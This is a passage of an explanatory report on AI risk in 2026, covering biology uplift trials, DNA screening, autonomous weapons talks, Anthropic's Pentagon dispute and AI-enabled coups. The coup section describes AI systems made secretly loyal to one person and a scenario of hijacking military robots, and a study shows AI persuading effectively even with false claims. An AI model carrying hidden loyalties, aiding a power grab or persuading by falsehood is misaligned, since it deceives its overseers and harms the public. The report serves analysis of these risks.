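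Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI might moderately reduce the success rate or more than double it. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

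The help also did not build up from task to task as it does in the invented five-step example. Three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to about 2.9, but the estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the same hard tasks stopped most people in both groups. On one of those tasks, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices had little basis for doubting these answers, though an expert might have caught the errors.

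Participants' own views fit Danzig's point about hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, AI users came to think less of its help, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users.

### Why the null result does not settle the matter for 2026

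The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the web group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The models have also improved. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, only about two weeks before the study ended. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 0.59 on a virology test with images, on which human experts had averaged 0.221. But Hong and colleagues found that high scores on such tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab, so a better score does not show how much the uplift has grown. They noted that newer AI tools built for biology make fewer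 of the sequence errors that held participants back, and that people will get better at using AI. They advised against treating their result as a worst case.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. Participants did not have to buy equipment, find materials, hide from the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real group could work for years, as Aum did, while the participants had eight weeks.

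The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Neither had authority over the trial's design, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

Developers' own trials have mostly been smaller and less like laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had run such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with help from a Claude model without safeguards. This kind of trial measures how much AI helps with planning, which may be where it helps most. Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5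 because it judged the model no more capable in this field than one it had already assessed.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges the biological and chemical abilities of its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known types of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the few specialists whose expertise is now the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team could get from design to use without recruiting any of them.

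In 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 decision was a precaution. In July Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had reached the threshold, and that it had already treated the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 as if it had. Anthropic later put Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same category. The definition gives no figure for "significantly help", so even a precise estimate of 1.4 times per task would not be enough to determine whether a model qualifies.

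In June Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the company's threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Given what Anthropic said about Mythos 5 in June, the model would have been difficult to clear under that wording. The new threshold is higher. It does name a more specific danger, which is useful because much ordinary scientific software gives experts significant help. But Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models were approaching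 it, which invites suspicion whatever its reasons.

The new definition covers the whole process from design to use, and a 2022 demonstration helps explain why. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina and colleagues, reported that a program for finding medicines had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers made none of the molecules. A list of candidates is still far from a weapon, because someone has to find out which ones work, produce them and deliver them.

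Long projects can also reveal differences between models that score similarly on short tests. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked both to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 produced all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 and another produced none, because the model got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cited this difference as part of its case that Opus 5 stays below CB-2, but the comparison rests on only three runs.

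Outsiders have begun to examine these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looked at the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that this later model also falls short of CB-2, and noted that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are slow, and developers now release models every few weeks.

Treating a model as CB-1 reduces risk only if the safeguards it triggers work. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also acknowledged that an attacker could probably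 have got a job with one of the contracting firms. The filters can be very strict for ordinary users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

### Screening DNA orders

A safeguard in one company's model doesn't prevent misuse of other models, including open-weight ones. Screening DNA orders works at a later stage, when someone has to turn a design into physical material. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Gammack described how companies like his own screen these orders in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening lowers the chance of success in the product above, whichever AI system the customer used.

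American nucleic acid suppliers began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. A presidential order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to the US government's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

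The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it will take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
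- check who their customers are;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that the screening software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely certified their own compliance.

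The policy's biggest gap is that it binds only buyers who use federal money. A private company, or an individual spending their own money, can still legally buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI pointed out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gammack made the same complaint from inside the industry, where a company that turns away a suspicious order may lose it to a less careful competitor.

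王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity specialists interviewed by *Science* had found further weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried about sequences below the minimum length and about orders split among suppliers, none of whom would see the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry out its role.

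AI may also make screening less effective, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss one that an AI system has redesigned while keeping its function. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for 7 of 10 target pathogens. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten, and the company was not confident that such results would carry over to real orders. Better screening would have to predict a sequence's function as well as check whether it resembles a known threat.

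Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it alongside American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies also have an interest in screening because suppliers, rather than model developers, bear the cost.

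An American screening law would not cover suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimated that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and proposed putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that Britain had issued only guidance, but that ministers were considering making screening a legal duty. Hopkins (2026) suggested in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty, but this would work only for companies that want American customers.

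Advocates of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 28% of suppliers would still let it through. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being refused and perhaps reported, but one who knew which suppliers were careless would face almost no risk. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

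Screening also offers no protection against chemical weapons or pathogens taken from nature. Gronvall considers it necessary, but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well, which would reduce the harm from an attack even if every earlier barrier failed. They would help just as much in a natural epidemic.

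## Weapons that select their own targets, in Geneva and in an American court

In 2026 Anthropic tried to refuse the US government two uses of Claude, including its use in weapons that attack without a person's approval. No treaty settled whether such weapons were acceptable. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed one for more than ten years, and in November they put off until 2028 deciding whether it should be binding.

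### Who decides to attack

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets once activated. It doesn't have to look like a robot or contain AI. A ship's gun, for example, needs only radar and one rule to fire at every incoming object above a certain speed. The Turkish news channel Anews pointed out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

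A remotely piloted drone may carry the same camera and explosives as a weapon that selects its own targets, but a pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires. Software that proposes targets is used earlier, to search photographs, intercepted calls or location data and produce a list. An officer then decides whether to attack anyone on it.

Whether a drone selects its own target can depend on how the pilot uses it. If the pilot picks out a lorry and the drone finishes the attack by itself after the enemy jams the radio link, a person has still chosen the target. If the pilot instead sends the drone to destroy any lorry it finds on a ten-kilometre stretch of road, the drone selects the target, which may be a lorry full of refugees.

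Human approval can also become a formality, with an officer approving every attack but software doing most of the choosing. If the software proposes 300 targets during a ten-hour shift, an officer who reviews all of them has two minutes for each to judge whether the software is right and whether civilians are nearby.

### What outsiders can know about battlefield use

Few people dispute that armed forces are building more autonomous functions into their weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. A Brazilian delegate told the November conference in Geneva that the weapons were already in use. Both were arguing for a treaty, and their general statements don't show that a machine chose the target in any particular attack.

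According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), drone operators in the war in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of aircraft instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but say a person will still decide whether to strike. Operators still control ground robots.

Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a person or the weapon chose the target, because the strike looks the same from the ground either way. Wreckage may include a camera and a processor, but it rarely shows whether the operator had switched on an autonomous mode. The attacking army holds the records that would settle the question, such as radio traffic, software settings and a log of approvals. It may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to impress buyers or frighten an enemy, or insist that a person approved the strike if someone questions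 whether the strike was legal.

Treaty inspectors would face the same problem, and their job would be harder than under older treaties, when they could count missiles. A software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon after the inspectors had left.

### Talks that need everyone's agreement

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols to regulate particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reported that the parties had adopted no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years.

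In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts reached consensus on "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch and its partners thought this was enough to start negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. According to RBC-Ukraine, however, the group reached consensus only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. On its face, that rule would have applied to software that proposes targets as well as to autonomous weapons.

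Pressure for a treaty grew in October, when 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. At least 35 of them are not parties to the convention, so they had no vote in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the convention's parties to agree on a treaty within a year.

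The Review Conference, which takes place every five years, opened on 16 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol.

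The verb "elaborate" was a compromise, chosen after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the parties to working towards binding law, whereas a mandate to elaborate an instrument can end in a non-binding declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said in Anews that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

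Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. The News International named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, named only the first two. The diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks and said the American delegation wanted a text everyone could accept. The Guardian also counted South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Nakamitsu regretted the "procedural disagreements" but, in her reported remarks, blamed no country.

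These accounts are compatible if we distinguish opposing a treaty from obstructing the talks. Several governments did not want binding rules, but only Russia is accused of trying to stop the conference from working, by unnamed diplomats on the opposing side.

### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. An army that uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants is already breaking the law. If a weapon can do so reliably, perhaps better than a frightened soldier, the reason to ban it is less clear. A treaty might also restrain only the states that comply with it. The United States told delegates that Donald Trump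 and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over these weapons, but it would not accept a binding obligation.

Even a highly accurate system can mistake many civilians for fighters when civilians greatly outnumber them. Suppose 20 fighters are hiding among 980 civilians, and a system classifies both groups correctly 95% of the time. It will identify 19 of the fighters but also mistake 49 civilians for fighters, so about 72% of the people it selects (49 of 68) will be civilians. A person who checks each case might catch many of these errors, but without that check the system would kill more civilians than fighters.

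The Red Cross is mainly concerned about predictability. A commander cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians without knowing roughly where and when the weapon will strike. The organisation wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Existing law requires "feasible" precautions, but each army judges what is feasible for its own weapons. A ban on targeting people would leave much less to interpretation, but outsiders would find it just as hard to confirm compliance.

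Campaigners add that delay favours whoever is already building the weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and criticised an American proposal to spend five years settling the mandate. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals. Such groups would ignore a treaty, but they would have fewer weapons to buy, steal or copy if states did not mass-produce them.

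Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. States bypassed the convention in a similar way in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty that neither the United States nor Russia joined. A ban on autonomous weapons agreed the same way might discourage some countries from acquiring them, but it would probably not bind those best able to build them.

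### Anthropic's two exceptions

Where no treaty applies, a supplier's contract can be one of the few specific limits on how an army uses AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

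In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

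Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

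Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two laws. That morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

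### The case for each side

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and the military answers to both. A company answers to its owners, so if it can forbid a use that the law permits, it gains a say over national defence that no voter gave it. Its next chief executive may also have worse judgement than the present one.

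Two episodes gave this objection some support. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit, which few commanders would want to do during an attack. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morals or reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

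Anthropic replied that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it had never tried to block a particular operation. It said that it was free to decline work, like any supplier. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company also knew from testing where its models fail. Its limits on Claude's use depended on the Pentagon keeping its promises in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor switch the model off.

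The democratic objection has more force against a supplier that grants exceptions one by one than against one that states fixed terms before the sale. A manufacturer that must approve each use of a bomb has some share in military command, which it would not gain by declining to make a certain kind of bomb. The exceptions Anthropic offered came closer to case-by-case approval than its public statements suggested.

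"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it excludes only what the law prohibits, and the Geneva talks have produced no specific prohibition on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that filling such gaps is the job of legislators, though Anthropic can reply that it has to decide what to sell before they act.

### Two laws and opposite rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon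 buys AI during a military conflict to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial loss. Anthropic had said it could lose up to billions of dollars.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 act |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Measures reviewed | One designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | The other designation |
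| Must the supplier have a hostile purpose? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural failings | Serious | Harmless |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The Pentagon won |

Congress passed what became section 3252 after senators warned in 2010 that suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this wording concerns covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms and argued in public, and the government could not explain why the company would turn to secret sabotage.

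The government's technical case also narrowed as the lawsuit went on. Michael had warned in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after delivering it and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

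The D.C. Circuit was interpreting different words. Section 4713 also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That definition doesn't require a bad motive. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the law applies to what the company does, whatever its reasons.

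Suppose a drone maker openly programs its aircraft never to fly over a hospital. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the maker would pose no supply chain risk, because it has hidden nothing and means the army no harm. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, however, programming that restriction counts as controlling how the drone works, and the Pentagon may exclude the maker if the restriction could endanger national security.

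The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which is better documented than secret sabotage. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the court's finding that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the same would happen in national security work. However, the one refusal episode that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The two disputed limits, on weapons and surveillance, were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce.

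The courts disagreed about free speech, and different statutory wording cannot explain why, since both applied the same Constitution to the same officials. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level was rising, and officials had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation.

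The scope of the measures explains part of this difference. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott of unrelated business. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. Measures this broad are hard to explain except as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors may use in defence work, which looks more like ordinary purchasing. Its majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

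The courts also differed over how much procedure matters. Lin found that Hegseth had never seriously considered milder measures, as section 3252 requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin refused to treat these failings as harmless, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind. The 2018 act normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to Lawfare, but the Pentagon used an accelerated process. The D.C. Circuit majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. That assumption is generous, because the decision was based partly on a technical claim that the government later abandoned.

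Henderson's dissent apparently concerned the definition of supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met that definition, but that would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### What the rulings leave open

The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Neither court ordered the military to accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

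On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The complaint is fair, because every manufacturer arranges how its product works. In the majority's view, the elected president and his secretary of war must weigh the competing risks, which leaves a contractor depending heavily on their restraint.

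The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those supporting a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and used Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI against the company (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In April, however, the D.C. Circuit had called the questions "novel and difficult" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The government had also appealed against Lin's provisional order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

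Some of Anthropic's allies also dislike leaving such limits to companies. In the Homeland Security News Wire, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed Lin's ruling. But he objected to a few powerful people settling the limits of surveillance in private contract talks, and he wanted Congress to write those limits into law. His argument overlaps with much of the Pentagon's point about unelected executives. It also applies to Anthropic's concessions, since the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions without a public vote.

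One supplier's refusal is a weak limit because the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in that agreement as "safety theater". By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, Michael said in MeriTalk, with models from OpenAI and Google going onto its classified networks.

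## AI as a means of seizing or keeping power

Even a president depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse an order. Their refusal may not stop the order, but it makes it slower to carry out and harder to hide. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official obeyed, but the order became a public scandal, and Nixon resigned the following August.

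People plotting a coup also need helpers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups have been rare in stable democracies.

Forethought, a research institute, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a democracy. Its argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can also control robots capable of replacing soldiers. No army has such robots yet.

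### Three ways to do without willing helpers

The simplest way to seize or keep power with AI is to replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. This could happen without a plot. Suppose a country fears war and rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first, and nobody may notice the omission until he gives an illegal order.

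Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI obey the law. But it is hard to write a rule that works in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. AI systems may also have less information than a human officer about their situation, which would make them easier to deceive.

Hidden loyalties are a different danger because the institution using the AI believes it is under proper control. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to its successor, until systems that answer to him are designing the army's robots. Such a system would have to work out for itself what would help its master and when to behave normally, which takes more than a backdoor (a planted response to a particular trigger). Forethought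 judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a leading model unnoticed, partly because of the technical work involved. If AI did that work, fewer people could notice.

A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. An American employee works about 1,800 hours a year, whereas a computer can run for all 8,760, so one copy of a human-level system could do the work of nearly five people. On this basis, Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, assuming that AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the estimates run from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size, too wide a range to show how big the advantage would be. But even 5 million extra researchers would matter a great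 deal if one company or official could assign them all to hacking or weapons.

### From a national AI project to martial law

One of Forethought's scenarios starts with a head of state and runs as follows.

1. The government merges AI development into a single project, citing national security.
2. It restricts the most dangerous abilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep access to the best hacking systems.
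3. The army replaces more and more of its soldiers with robots.
4. The legislature opposes the president's plans.
5. The president uses the hacking systems to break into many military robots at once, disabling some and taking control of others.
6. He imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

People could adopt a single project, restricted access and robot soldiers because they seemed like sensible policies at the time, without intending a coup. The plan is most likely to fail when the president tries to seize the robots, because he has to capture or disable enough of them at once that the rest of the armed forces cannot fight back. He could plausibly do this if one project's AI designed nearly all the robots, since they may then share the same flaws. If several suppliers built them with different software, or if officers have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI, many units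 will remain outside his control, and he would have started a civil war with an uncertain outcome.

### Watching everyone

Rulers have long been able to spy on any given person, but not on a whole population at once. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, an essay on a personal blog, gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which infiltrated private lives very effectively but could not watch every citizen. If a million people each spent half an hour a day on the telephone, listening to all of it would take 62,500 officers working eight-hour shifts. With software that transcribes calls and searches them for signs of dissent, officers would only need to review the conversations it flags.

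In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China. The app fed a central system that combined personal records and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for something as minor as using an unusual amount of electricity. The system still needed a large police force, since officers collected much of the information by hand and visited the people it flagged. Today's AI can read and summarise far more material than the software of 2019, but police are still needed to make arrests.

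A government might not need new legal powers to use AI against its opponents. Forethought notes that many governments lack the staff to fully use the powers they already have. With cheap AI labour, an official could search every opponent's tax returns, permits and old messages for an offence and leave supporters alone, and each prosecution might still be lawful. Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance in its dispute with the Pentagon.

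Martin describes a scenario in which governments introduce surveillance because they really need to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, and then extend it to other uses. The worse the threat from terrorists with AI, the easier it is to justify monitoring that a later ruler could abuse.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at changing minds. The four experiments involved 6,923 participants and ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

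| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

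The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell when a claim was false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, so a propagandist would lose little persuasive power by lying.

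In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

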